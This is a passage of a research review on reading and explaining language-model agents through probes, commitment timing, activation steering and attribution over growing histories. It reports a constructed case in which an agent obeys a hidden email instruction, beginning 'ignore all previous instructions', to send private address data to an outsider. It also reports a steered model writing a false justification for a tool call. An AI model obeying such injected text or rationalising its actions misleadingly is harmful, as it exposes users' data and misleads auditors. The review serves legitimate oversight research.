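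The researchers trained it on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed the activations about as accurately as the best ordinary autoencoder, and both had an error of 0.139 on web text. The predictable part made up roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction by size. When they separated slow from fast changes in the activations, the predictable part matched the slow changes with a similarity of 0.75 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with about 0.36 for ordinary autoencoders.

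On stories, the predictable part grouped words by the event they belonged to, while ordinary autoencoders mostly grouped them by the word itself, putting one "and" with another wherever they occurred. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb, the predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while the ordinary autoencoders' features linked them according to the misleading one.

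This looks useful for long tasks, because a role or a standing assumption about a file changes slowly, and an ordinary dictionary tends to miss such content. But Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that they still assume the new parts are independent of one another. They also didn't test whether the predictable part keeps the same meaning throughout a conversation. Their model had 2 billion parameters, fewer than the smallest Gemma in the DeepMind study, and that Gemma's factuality readings barely changed.

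## How many steps ahead a plan can be read from activations

The probes discussed so far read what a model treats as true, but researchers can also train probes to read what an agent is about to do. If an agent's activations contain a plan, a reading at step 10 should also predict steps 11, 12 and 13, so the explanation would stay valid for several steps. The most direct measurements come from a small model that navigates mazes, where a reading predicted the next move fairly well but rarely got the next five moves right.

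### An agent in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on square grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The prompt shows the whole grid as text, with a symbol marking each cell as a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. The model reasons in writing and then chooses to go up, down, left or right. The software makes the move and sends a new prompt with the updated grid. Mazes suit this question because a standard search algorithm can find the shortest route. On grids without obstacles, all of the agent's moves were optimal, compared with only 66.6% in the densest mazes.

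The researchers first trained a probe to recover the map from the activations at the last tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. The probe takes these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicts what that cell contains. Repeating this for every cell produces a decoded map. A small neural network got about 70% of cells right, and up to 75.7% on 11×11 grids, where a linear probe got 39.1%. The decoded maps often showed the agent or the goal in several neighboring cells, but the best guess for each was on average less than two cells off, even on the largest grids.

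On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. This suggests that the agent was often heading for the goal with a poor idea of where things were. But the figure was highest on fairly open grids, where two of the four moves often lead toward the goal, so a slightly wrong map can easily make a bad move look good. The agent's moves also matched the best route on the decoded map somewhat less often than they matched the best route on the real grid.

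### Decoding ten moves at once

To look for a plan, Arghal and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the agent's next ten moves from activations at just three tokens. The probe is a small transformer with one slot for each move. They trained it on 3,000 runs through the mazes and tested it on 300 others, using activations from either just before or just after the model reasoned about its first move.

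The probe predicts all ten moves at once, without using its prediction for one move to predict another. An autoregressive decoder, which predicts each move from its earlier predictions, could have produced a plan that the activations didn't contain. For example, after predicting "right, right", it could predict "right" again simply because agents in corridors tend to keep going in the same direction.

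The researchers scored the probe by prefix accuracy, the share of runs in which the first N predicted moves all match the moves the agent made. Guessing evenly among four moves gives 0.25^N. For a single move, the best probe scored 66.5% after reasoning and 41.5% before it. The after-reasoning probe scored higher for up to four moves, but the before-reasoning probe scored higher from five moves on.

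The table compares the before-reasoning scores with uniform random guessing and with a probe that has a 41.5% chance of being right on each move, independent of its errors on other moves.

| Moves in a row | Even guessing | Independent errors | Probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 0.2% | 3.8% |

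At five moves, the probe is right about six times as often as it would be if its errors were independent (0.415^5 ≈ 1.2%). Its successes therefore cluster, with the whole sequence right on some grids and a failure on the first move on many others. After reasoning, the pattern is the opposite. If every move were as easy to decode as the first, a probe with independent errors would get five in a row right about 13% of the time (0.665^5). The after-reasoning probe scored below 7.3%, so the later moves must be harder to decode than the first, and the probe mostly picks up the next move.

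Arghal and colleagues conclude that the activations before reasoning contain a rough long-range plan and that reasoning shifts the emphasis to the immediate choice. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a less interesting explanation, that the probe does well mainly on easy grids. Suppose a tenth of the grids are easy, perhaps because the agent walks in a straight line, and the probe predicts each move correctly 93% of the time on those and 36% of the time on the rest. It would then predict a single move correctly about 42% of the time and all five moves in a sequence 7.5% of the time, very close to the real results. The one-shot design doesn't rule this out, because a probe that detects only the direction "right" can still predict "right" for all ten moves.

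If the probe were solving the maze itself, a larger probe should do better, but a four-layer version did not consistently beat the two-layer one. A tougher baseline, such as always repeating the first predicted move, would also strengthen the evidence. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which looks for planning in ordinary text, compares its probes with a baseline that uses only token frequencies. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that readable information about the future may reflect anticipation, or may be useful for the current prediction, without being a plan.

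The crossing at five moves should also be interpreted with some care, because the average route was 4.93 moves long. Beyond that point, many routes have ended, and the scores depend partly on how well the probe predicts route length, which it typically got wrong by one move.

Prefix accuracy is a strict measure because one wrong move makes the whole sequence count as wrong, and two equally short routes can begin with different moves. The agent's choices are also partly random (the temperature was 0.7), so even a perfect reading of its intentions would miss some moves. The study does not include new readings at later steps, which would be needed to estimate how well an earlier reading stays valid.

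This agent can't carry a plan from one step to the next, because each prompt contains the current grid and nothing about earlier moves or reasoning. A reading of its activations at the first step predicts the fifth move only if the model's policy is consistent enough that, starting afresh each time, it keeps choosing moves that fit the same route.

### The map fades within a single step

Arghal and colleagues also compared the maps decoded before and after a single bout of reasoning. The map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, although the grid in the prompt stayed the same.

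In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in a follow-up with the same model, using one 9×9 grid where the agent has to fetch a key to pass a locked door. A probe placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time before the agent reasoned, and 60.8% of the time after. The accuracy of probes for whether the agent held the key and whether the door was open fell from 100% to about 89% in both cases.

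This probably happens because the activations just before an action mostly serve to produce that action. The model hasn't necessarily lost the map, since the grid is still in its context, where later tokens can draw on it again. Anyone monitoring a long task therefore can't compare a reading taken before reasoning at step 10 with one taken after reasoning at step 200. Part of any difference would come from where in the step each reading was taken, rather than from a change in the agent.

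### When the agent settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues also examined what happens during the reasoning. They cut it off at up to 80 points per decision, added a fixed phrase that demands an answer, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. The most probable move is the agent's preferred move at that point. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes again:

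k* = min{k : âⱼ = âₖ for all j ≥ k}

Here âₖ is the preferred move at point k. The agent commits at the fifth point, after three switches, if its preferred moves at eight points are right, right, up, right, up, up, up, up.

Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 0.49 of the way through the reasoning, and the preferred move switched 6.0 times on average before that. In 753 decisions, the researchers also found a sentence in which the model settled on its move in writing. The preferred move had almost always stabilized before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens, compared with a median reasoning length of 1,480 tokens. In 37% of decisions, commitment came before the text had named any move as a candidate, so the model wasn't just repeating a move it had already mentioned.

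An explanation taken during the first half of the reasoning may therefore describe a preference that is about to change. In the second half, the text may still discuss alternatives the agent is now unlikely to choose.

Commitment can be identified only in hindsight, though. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preferred move later switched at least once in 8.9% of cases. Some early commitments may also be defaults that the reasoning never overturned. Before any reasoning, the model gave "right" a probability of 0.66 in decisions that ended in "right", but gave "up" and "down" a probability of only 0.14 in decisions that ended in those moves. The model also committed earliest in decisions to go right.

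### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern outside mazes by cutting off models' reasoning on math, logic and science questions. GPT-OSS-20B's answer settled between 43% and 68% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the set of questions, which agrees well with the maze result. Gemma 4 26B's answer often settled after only 13% to 23%.

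They then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on hard math problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers up to the settling point, and in 95% when they altered a fifth of those after it. When they altered half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore matters much less to the answer, but it still has some effect.

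The two studies disagree about whether the model settles on an answer suddenly or gradually. Scalena and colleagues found that most of the rise in confidence usually came at a single sentence, with the largest jump typically 4.6 times the second largest. Okcu and colleagues saw a gradual change. The difference may come from the tasks, since a math answer can appear all at once when a calculation is finished, whereas all four moves are available from the start. Scalena and colleagues also left out questions that the model could answer without reasoning.

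How early a model settles on an answer also depends on how difficult the question is. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) trained probes on two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mainly test recall, the probes could often read the final answer almost from the start. For example, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times in its text, while the probe gave one answer a probability of more than 90% throughout. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

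The second thoughts in the text were also at least partly genuine. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization were about half as common in responses where the probe was confident from start to finish as in other responses. If this carries over to agents, written reasoning should be a better guide to hard decisions than to routine ones, which may be settled before the agent starts writing.

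### The belief-action gap

Being able to read where an agent thinks it is doesn't guarantee that its move follows from that. Okcu and colleagues measure the mismatch with what they call the belief-action gap. They combine two estimates. One is a belief q, the probabilities that the probes assign to the possible states of the maze (the agent's position, the key and the door). The other is a value for each state, which they infer from the agent's choices by finding values that make those choices probable. The gap is

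R = max over a′ of E_q[v(s, a′)] − E_q[v(s, a)]

where v(s, a) is the value of the state that move a leads to from state s, E_q is the average over the belief, and a is the move the agent made. A gap of zero means that no other move looks better given the belief.

In an invented example, the probe assigns 80% probability to a cell where going up is worth 5 and going right is worth 2. It assigns the other 20% to a cell where going up is worth 0 and going right is worth 4. On average, going up is worth 4.0 and going right is worth 2.4, so the gap is 1.6 if the agent goes right.

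Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the agent's moves and its apparent beliefs and preferences fell from 0.467 when it had to answer without reasoning to 0.268 after it reasoned. The decoded belief became more uncertain after reasoning, so the better fit doesn't seem to come from a clearer picture of the maze.

Direct questions gave a similar result. The researchers asked the model about its surroundings at many points in its reasoning, for example whether there was a wall to its left. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with at least one of its six answers switching between right and wrong. In three other decisions, the agent walked into a wall even though it could correctly report that the way was blocked. Explaining a failure by saying that the agent didn't know something may therefore be wrong.

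The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the agent's moves after reasoning and 29.2% before it. The researchers also fitted these values separately for the two stages, so the two gaps are not on quite the same scale. The gap also shrank, from 0.316 to 0.199, on states that the probes had not seen in training.

### Readable is not the same as causal

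A probe can predict a move without explaining it. If the agent went right because of what the probe reads in its activations, different activations would have led to a different move. Researchers can test this by editing the activations.

Arghal and colleagues used activation patching, copying in activations from a run where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The two runs required different moves, so a successful patch should have changed the agent's move. Patching a single layer changed the move in 0 of 456 attempts, including those at the tokens where their probes had worked. Patching all layers at once always changed the move. But copying every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so this result provides little evidence about where the decision happens.

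Okcu and colleagues edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could detect how decided the agent was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. At the best layer, replacing the activations at all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

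Editing the text worked far better. The researchers added a sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the agent's second choice was the correct move. That choice became the preferred move in every case where the model's probability for its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. A commitment in this sense is therefore reversible. It is stable as long as the agent keeps writing its own text, but a tool result with a contrary claim might be enough to undo it.

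The readable information may still play a role even though the edits failed. The probe in the last experiment measured how decided the agent was, while the edit tried to change which move it chose, and these may be separate. A negative result can also depend on the editing method. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how models handle syntax, reports that pushing activations along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but patching in another example's activations at the same layer did.

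Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) give a clear counterexample in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool or answer without one. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 AUROC on each of the two models and two benchmarks. Steering along the corresponding direction changed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases at the strongest setting with reasoning switched on, while steering along a direction from an unrelated task changed none.

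The models' reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it generated a justification for setting the volume to 100 and then made the call. Anyone who relied on that justification would have concluded that the model misread the request, when an edit to the activations had caused the call.

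Several differences might explain why steering worked here and not in the maze. The models were different, and Esakkiraja and colleagues did not try to steer GPT-OSS-20B, whose architecture would have needed another technique. They also steered throughout the prompt and the generation, whereas the maze edits covered a short window. Whether to use a tool may also be simpler for a model to represent than which of four directions to take.

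*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together are a stricter test than either alone, which seems right for explanations of agents. A reading that only correlates with the action may still help predict it, but there is less reason to expect the correlation to hold when the context changes. Even passing both tests is no guarantee, as the reversed effect of steering on Gemma's chakra answers shows.

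### Adding a history

GPT-OSS-20B is a small model by current standards, and a maze with four possible moves is far simpler than a software project. Neither maze study includes an accumulating history, so they show what happens within a step and over a few independent steps, not over a long task. Arghal and colleagues tried a version where fog hid most of the maze and the agent received its past moves and conversation, but they dropped this version because GPT-OSS-20B performed so badly, backtracking needlessly and running into walls. Its reasoning almost never mentioned its past actions. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also focused on its current position and walked toward known dead ends.

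*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) proposes a measure of commitment that could work for longer tasks. It involves running the agent several times on the same input and comparing the activations at the same step of each run. If they are very similar, the agent has settled on one interpretation. Unlike the forced choices, this doesn't require a short list of possible answers. But the paper points out that an agent can settle on the same interpretation in every run and still be wrong.

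Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how long a written plan affects an agent whose history does grow. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on household tasks in a text game and asked it early on to write out its plan, which then stayed in the context. They also replayed the same actions and observations without the exchange about the plan. Just before each action, they compared the activations in the two versions:

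contrast = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without)

The contrast is 0 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction. It averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. By this measure, most of the plan's distinct effect on the activations was gone by the second action.

The agent had not necessarily abandoned the plan, however. Both versions included the agent's later thoughts, which can restate parts of the plan, so the version without it gradually got some of it back. The two histories also differed in length. And in a small exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over the episode to about 0.13, so the quick fading isn't universal. (Losing a written plan to compaction is a separate problem, because here it stayed in one of the two contexts throughout.)

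A growing history might make an agent easier to predict. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had two models generate random samples and tried to predict later tokens from their activations. As in the maze, predictions were much worse for steps further ahead, but they improved as the context filled with more of the model's own output. An agent that can see its last 50 moves may follow a plan more consistently than one that starts fresh at every step, so its plans may be readable more than five moves ahead.

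## Crediting an action to parts of a growing history

An attribution is easier for people to check than a probe's score because it credits the action to text they can read. But the context grows with every step, and new text can change how much the agent's choice depends on old text.

The simplest method is leave-one-out attribution, which removes one part of the context and measures how much less probable the model's output becomes. *AttriBoT* (2024) gives the formula

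credit(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the part in question, C the whole context, Q the user's question and R the response. For an agent, R is the action. Scoring 100 parts takes 101 passes through the model, one with everything present and one without each part, so the method gets expensive when the history is long.

### Finding the component, then the sentence

*The Why Behind the Action* adapts attribution to agents in two stages. The method first cuts the record of an episode into components. Each component is a single observation or action and has one of five types: user message, thought, tool call, observation or memory. The method then keeps the action a fixed and feeds the history back to the model one component at a time. After each addition, it computes how probable the action has become and how much the latest component added:

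ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The gain gᵢ is the credit for component i. The components with the largest gains go on to the second stage, which scores each of their sentences. If H is the history up to and including the component, the score for sentence s is the sum of two quantities:

drop = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s)

hold = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H)

The drop is large if the action depends on the sentence, and the hold is high if the sentence is enough by itself. Adding them cancels log p(a | H) and leaves log p(a | s) − log p(a | H without s), which compares the action's log-probability given only the sentence with its log-probability given the rest of H. Because H stops at the component in question, the score excludes anything the agent read later.

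The researchers tried this on eight episodes they constructed with Llama 3.1 70B. In one, a family finance assistant instructed to be very frugal recommends a $1,000 ergonomic chair. The method gave the most credit to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and within that message, to a sentence about earning $800. In another episode, an email contains a hidden instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the agent obeys. Here the sentence telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions received the most credit. The method also handled harmless cases, such as a delivery agent that moves a package to the garage after a storm warning.

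To measure accuracy, five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was among them 93.75% of the time. Leave-one-out scored 81.25%, as did ContextCite, which fits a simple linear model to the effects of many random removals. These figures equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may come down to two items. The annotators picked sentences that looked like good reasons for the action, which aren't necessarily the ones that influenced the model. The test started from components that the first stage had picked, so it provides little evidence about whether that stage picks the right ones.

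### A harder test

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the first stage on 1,351 episodes from three existing collections of agent tasks. The agent does its job in 409 episodes, does something unsafe in 532 and refuses an unsafe request in 410. Each episode has one component labeled as the primary cause. Some of the unsafe episodes also have labels for the steps that spread an attack and those that carried it out.

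Revealing the history one component at a time ranked the labeled cause first in 36.9% of episodes, while leave-one-out, which removes each component in turn, did so in 53.7% (see table). Both methods did worse when other components came between the cause and the action.

| Behavior | One at a time: cause just before | One at a time: cause further back | Leave-one-out: cause just before | Leave-one-out: cause further back |
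|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | 41.3% | 30.1% | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | 18.0% | 12.7% | 94.6% | 44.6% |

The perfect scores mean little, because those episodes usually offered only a system message and the user's request to choose from. Chen and colleagues suggest that leave-one-out fell to 12.0% because the components in between offer competing explanations. Repetition may also contribute, though they did not test this. An agent working on a request tends to restate it in its thoughts, so removing the original may change little.

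Leave-one-out also had trouble tracing attacks back to their origins. The three components it ranked highest included 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out an unsafe action, depending on the collection, but only 21% to 29% of the steps through which the attack had spread.

The "long-horizon" episodes were fairly short, averaging 7 to 22 components depending on the collection and the behavior, and the cause typically came two to four components before the action. A language model helped write the labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some episodes have other plausible explanations. Requiring exactly one primary cause also suits a planted instruction better than a decision made for several reasons.

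### Two questions about one action

An action can combine several decisions, each with its own source, so different questions about the same action can have different correct answers. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. If an auditor asks why the agent chose to cancel, the chain starts at a rule about passenger numbers in the airline's policy and runs through the steps where the agent settled on canceling and the user confirmed. If the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the chain starts at the user's request.

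They built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions, covering which policy governed an action, where a value came from, how a failure spread and what led to unsafe behavior. Their method compares the agent's action with an alternative that lacks the element in question, such as going ahead without committing to that reservation number. It then measures how sensitive this comparison is to each part of the history, giving extra weight to parts relevant to the question. A system that combines three small open models found the right source for 64.5% of the questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that simply read the whole record.

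To check that the ranking depended on the question, the researchers changed the question in 40 episodes while keeping the action fixed. They scored each ranking as one divided by the position of the correct source, so a score of 1 means that source came first. The average was 0.671 with the original question, 0.510 with a vague one and 0.355 with a question about another aspect of the action. The rankings for that last question scored 0.695 when measured against its own correct source.

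An attribution is hard to check later if it doesn't include the question it answers. The line about billing may explain why the booking agent left parser.py alone, but not why it chose the new file's name.

The small models were explaining actions that another model had taken, and those that agreed more with the acting model's choices were not consistently better at finding sources. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a trace through the visible history, not a causal account of the acting model's computation. Such a trace doesn't show what the agent would have done without the source.

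### When the history repeats itself

For a given model, question and way of removing text, a leave-one-out score depends on which part of the context is removed, which action is being explained and what else is in the history. Changing any of these gives a different quantity, even if the credited text stays the same.

Suppose note A is the line about billing in the booking agent's notes, and the action is leaving the parser alone. At step 30, a tool result repeats the warning. Credit is the difference between two probabilities, and the numbers are invented.

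| | With A | Without A | Credit for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Step 30 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

A's credit has fallen from 0.70 to 0.02, although the note and the action are unchanged. With log-probabilities, which the published methods use, it falls from 1.50 to 0.02. The agent may rely on the warning as much as before and simply have two copies of it, but an observer who tracked only this score would conclude that the agent no longer relied on the warning.

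Removing both copies together would distinguish these cases. If the probability then drops to 0.20, the choice still depends on the warning, and the explanation "it left the parser alone because of the billing warning" holds. If it stays near 0.88, the choice depends on something else, and the explanation no longer holds.

Suppose that it drops to 0.20, and that removing only the tool result leaves the probability at 0.89. Different methods would then divide the same 0.70 in very different ways:

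| Method | Note A | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Reveal in order | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Average over both orders | 0.355 | 0.345 |
| Remove both | 0.70 together | |

Revealing the history in order gives more credit to whichever copy came first. Averaging the credit over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It splits the credit almost evenly between the copies, so A's share still falls by about half when a copy appears.

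Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose crediting each part only with information that the rest of the context doesn't supply. They prove that two exact copies then both score zero. This stops repetition from inflating a source's importance, but a reader could easily take the zeros to mean that the warning is irrelevant. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the original parts' scores unchanged, but this can't be true of an exact copy, which by their own proof reduces the original's score to zero.

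Repetition has a large effect in practice, at least when models answer questions about documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, gave four models six pages at a time, chosen so that the needed fact appeared more than once. For 41% to 56% of the questions that a model had answered correctly, covering the officially marked location left the answer correct, but covering every known copy made it wrong. These figures are based on only 25 to 32 questions per model. ContextCite divided the credit among the copies. The marked passage got about a third of the credit that a passage without copies would get, and all the copies together got about the full amount.

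When a fact appears more than once in the history, Yuan and colleagues distinguish three things an auditor might want to know: whether a particular passage is necessary, whether the answer depends on the fact, and which copy of the fact the model used. Removing one copy shows whether that passage is necessary, and removing every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but neither shows which copy the model used.

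Joint removal also requires finding the copies. The paper's automatic detector found 55% of the pages with copies, and 68% of the pages it selected contained copies. Covering every passage that contained the same key words or numbers removed the answer at least as reliably, but covered three times the area.

### Copies that the agent makes itself

Crediting an action to parts of an agent's history is also difficult because the agent writes some of that history. By step 30, the booking agent has restated the billing warning in its own thoughts and created a file that corrects the times. That file is now a reason to leave the parser alone, and deleting every copy of the warning would not remove it.

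*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes this as the difference between a direct and a total effect. A step can have almost no direct effect on the final decision but a large total effect, because it changed what the agent did in between. The paper also argues against removing a step, because the resulting history would be unlike any the agent would normally encounter. Its alternatives include resampling the step's action from the same model and forcing a different action or observation. To measure the note's total effect, researchers would have to go back to step 7, show the agent a notes file without the warning, and let it continue.

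Attribution can also give the agent's latest reasoning credit that belongs to earlier parts of the history. In their maze study, Okcu and colleagues moved partial reasoning from one decision into the prompt of another, using 396 pairs in which the agent had made different moves. The model gave the move associated with the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move associated with the prompt. Crediting the latest reasoning may therefore be correct but fail to explain why the agent reasoned that way.

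### What one explanation can rule out

How much does an attribution at step 10 reveal about step 30? Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give a formal answer to a simpler version of this question, in a paper first posted in August 2025. Let F be the set of functions that a model could be, given what the user already knows about it. Seeing the model's output for one input narrows this set to F_predict, the functions that give the same output there. Seeing an explanation narrows it to F_explain, the functions that also have the same explanation there. The explanation is informative if it can rule out some behavior on other inputs:

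Pr_S(F_explain|_S ⊊ F_predict|_S) > 0

Here S is a random sample of inputs, and |_S restricts the functions to that sample. The formula requires a positive probability that F_explain allows fewer patterns of outputs on S than F_predict does.

A gradient explanation reports how steeply the model's output changes with its input. This is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because for any finite sample, one can change the function in a tiny region around the explained input to produce any gradient there without changing its outputs on the sample.

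The gradient becomes informative if its size has a limit and it can't change faster than a known rate β. For a function of one variable, the slope then satisfies

f′(x) ≥ f′(x₀) − β|x − x₀|

If the slope at x₀ is 0.7 and β is 0.1, the function must keep rising up to a distance of 7 from x₀. If β is unknown, the reading is not guaranteed to hold over any particular distance.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth is limited. Where one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too. An explanation can avoid this if it guarantees something about a whole region of inputs. For example, identifying the nearest input with a different output is informative even for complex functions, because every closer input must have the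 original output.

A leave-one-out result comes with no such guarantee. It shows what the model does in two contexts, one with the note and one without. Applying the result at step 30 requires also assuming that the model's dependence on the note changes slowly between the old context and the new one. In the invented example, a single tool result made that assumption false.

The theorems cover tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work. Their standard is also strict, counting only what an explanation rules out with certainty. An old attribution may still be good evidence if language models behave regularly enough, but researchers have to establish that regularity by experiment.

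### Feature scores and complete records

Instead of scoring parts of the input, a judge can read the whole record, as a language model did in the study by Chaduvula and colleagues. The study's ordinary classification task was sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. Small changes to the input left the ranking of important words much the same for a simple classifier (rank correlation 0.86), but less so for a small neural network (0.61).

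The judge, GPT-5, checked the records of agents on two benchmarks against six rules, without knowing which runs had succeeded. The ratio of 2.7 for losing track of the task's state comes from 50 airline customer-service tasks, where the judge found such errors in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, and the others 73.5%. In a typical case, the agent's understanding of the booking drifted from the actual booking until a late tool call could no longer succeed.

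This pattern did not appear on the other benchmark, which involved web research. State-tracking errors there were slightly less common in failed runs (a ratio of 0.90), though only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The airline percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. The numbers are small either way, and the association doesn't establish that the tracking errors caused the failures.

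For the comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues turned each airline run into six yes/no features, one per rule, and trained a small model to predict success from them. Keeping to the user's intent ranked first by SHAP score, followed by state tracking and correct tool use. These scores explain the small model's predictions. They can't show where a particular run went wrong, because the features leave out the order of events. But the experiment never removed parts of an agent's history to measure the effect on its next action, so it doesn't show that the methods described above would fail too.

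The judge's reading can locate the step where the agent's understanding of the booking went wrong, but it doesn't test whether correcting that step would have changed the outcome.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to follow one part of an agent's history through an episode and repeatedly measure its credit for the same kind of action, though three studies come close.

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *AGORA*, removed single past steps and sampled the agent's next action four times with the step and four times without it. They did this for 21,523 combinations of a past step and a current situation, from 1,244 episodes, to train a small model that selects which steps to remove from an agent's context. Sorting such data by the age of the removed step would be a good start. But the score is the share of paired samples that differ, so it includes differences caused by random sampling.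 An agent that chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 will differ in 32% of pairs even if the removed step has no effect.

*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) measures how long an agent's reasoning remains useful. The researchers kept the reasoning in successful episodes up to a chosen turn, deleted all later reasoning, and checked how often Qwen3.5-9B still chose the original actions. Some reasoning supported only the next action, and some supported several. But the later actions and observations stayed in the context, so the agent could also have inferred what to do from those.

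*AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a team of agents like a production line on which a flaw at one stage passes to the next. It fits a linear model to records of the team's work to estimate how strongly the input to one stage affects later ones. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running the agents again. But when the model uses the same equations at every stage, influence depends only on the number of stages in between, so the model would not capture a sudden loss of credit when a tool result repeats an earlier note.

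A direct experiment could use the booking agent. Researchers would plant the billing warning early in many episodes and save each episode at steps 10, 30, 60, 100 and 200. At each saved point, the agent would face the same kind of choice between editing the parser and working around it. Shortly before step 30, a random half of the episodes would get a tool result that repeats the warning, and the rest would get one of equal length that doesn't.

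The researchers would then measure the agent's choice with the full context, without the note, without its copies, and without both the note and its copies. Removing an unrelated passage of the same length would show how much removal alone affects the choice. They would also have to turn compaction off at first, because leave-one-out can't score a note that a summary has already dropped.

If the agent runs on an open model, researchers can read the probability of each choice directly. Otherwise, they need forked replays, which make small credits hard to measure. With 50 restarts per condition, a credit of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough. But even with 1,000 restarts, a credit of 0.02 would have a standard error of about 0.014, which is too large to distinguish the credit reliably from zero.

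The attribution from step 10 would predict the effect of each later removal, and comparing it with a fresh attribution at each point would show whether it was still valid. If A's own credit fell after the tool result appeared but the joint credit of all copies of the warning stayed level, repetition would explain the change. If the joint credit also fell, that would mean the agent now depended less on the warning itself.

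## An agent's stated positions before and after it reads and argues

Probes need access to a model's internals, and attributions may need hundreds of extra runs. Asking the agent requires neither. If the booking agent writes at step 10 that it won't touch other teams' code, its developers may treat this as a forecast for the rest of the task. The forecast is accurate only if the agent keeps to that position, in what it says and what it does, as its context grows.

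In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (November 2025), Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked a model for its position, had it fill its context by reading or arguing, and then asked again.

### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a question for ten rounds. In the persuasion tests, one model tried to persuade another using an assigned technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading tests, the model summarized a political text of up to 80,000 words, such as Marx's *Capital* or Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*. In the research tests, it looked up the same works on the web and wrote a report.

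The model stated its position by choosing between two statements, such as one for and one against stricter immigration controls. A "shift" means its second choice differed from its first. After the model had read or done research, the researchers also gave it small tasks with tools. In one, it works at a border checkpoint and must approve or deny an applicant whose documents are missing. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which position the action implied.

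The table shows the percentage of positions and actions that changed.

| Model | Debate: position | Debate: decision | Reading: position | Reading: tool choice | Research: position | Research: tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
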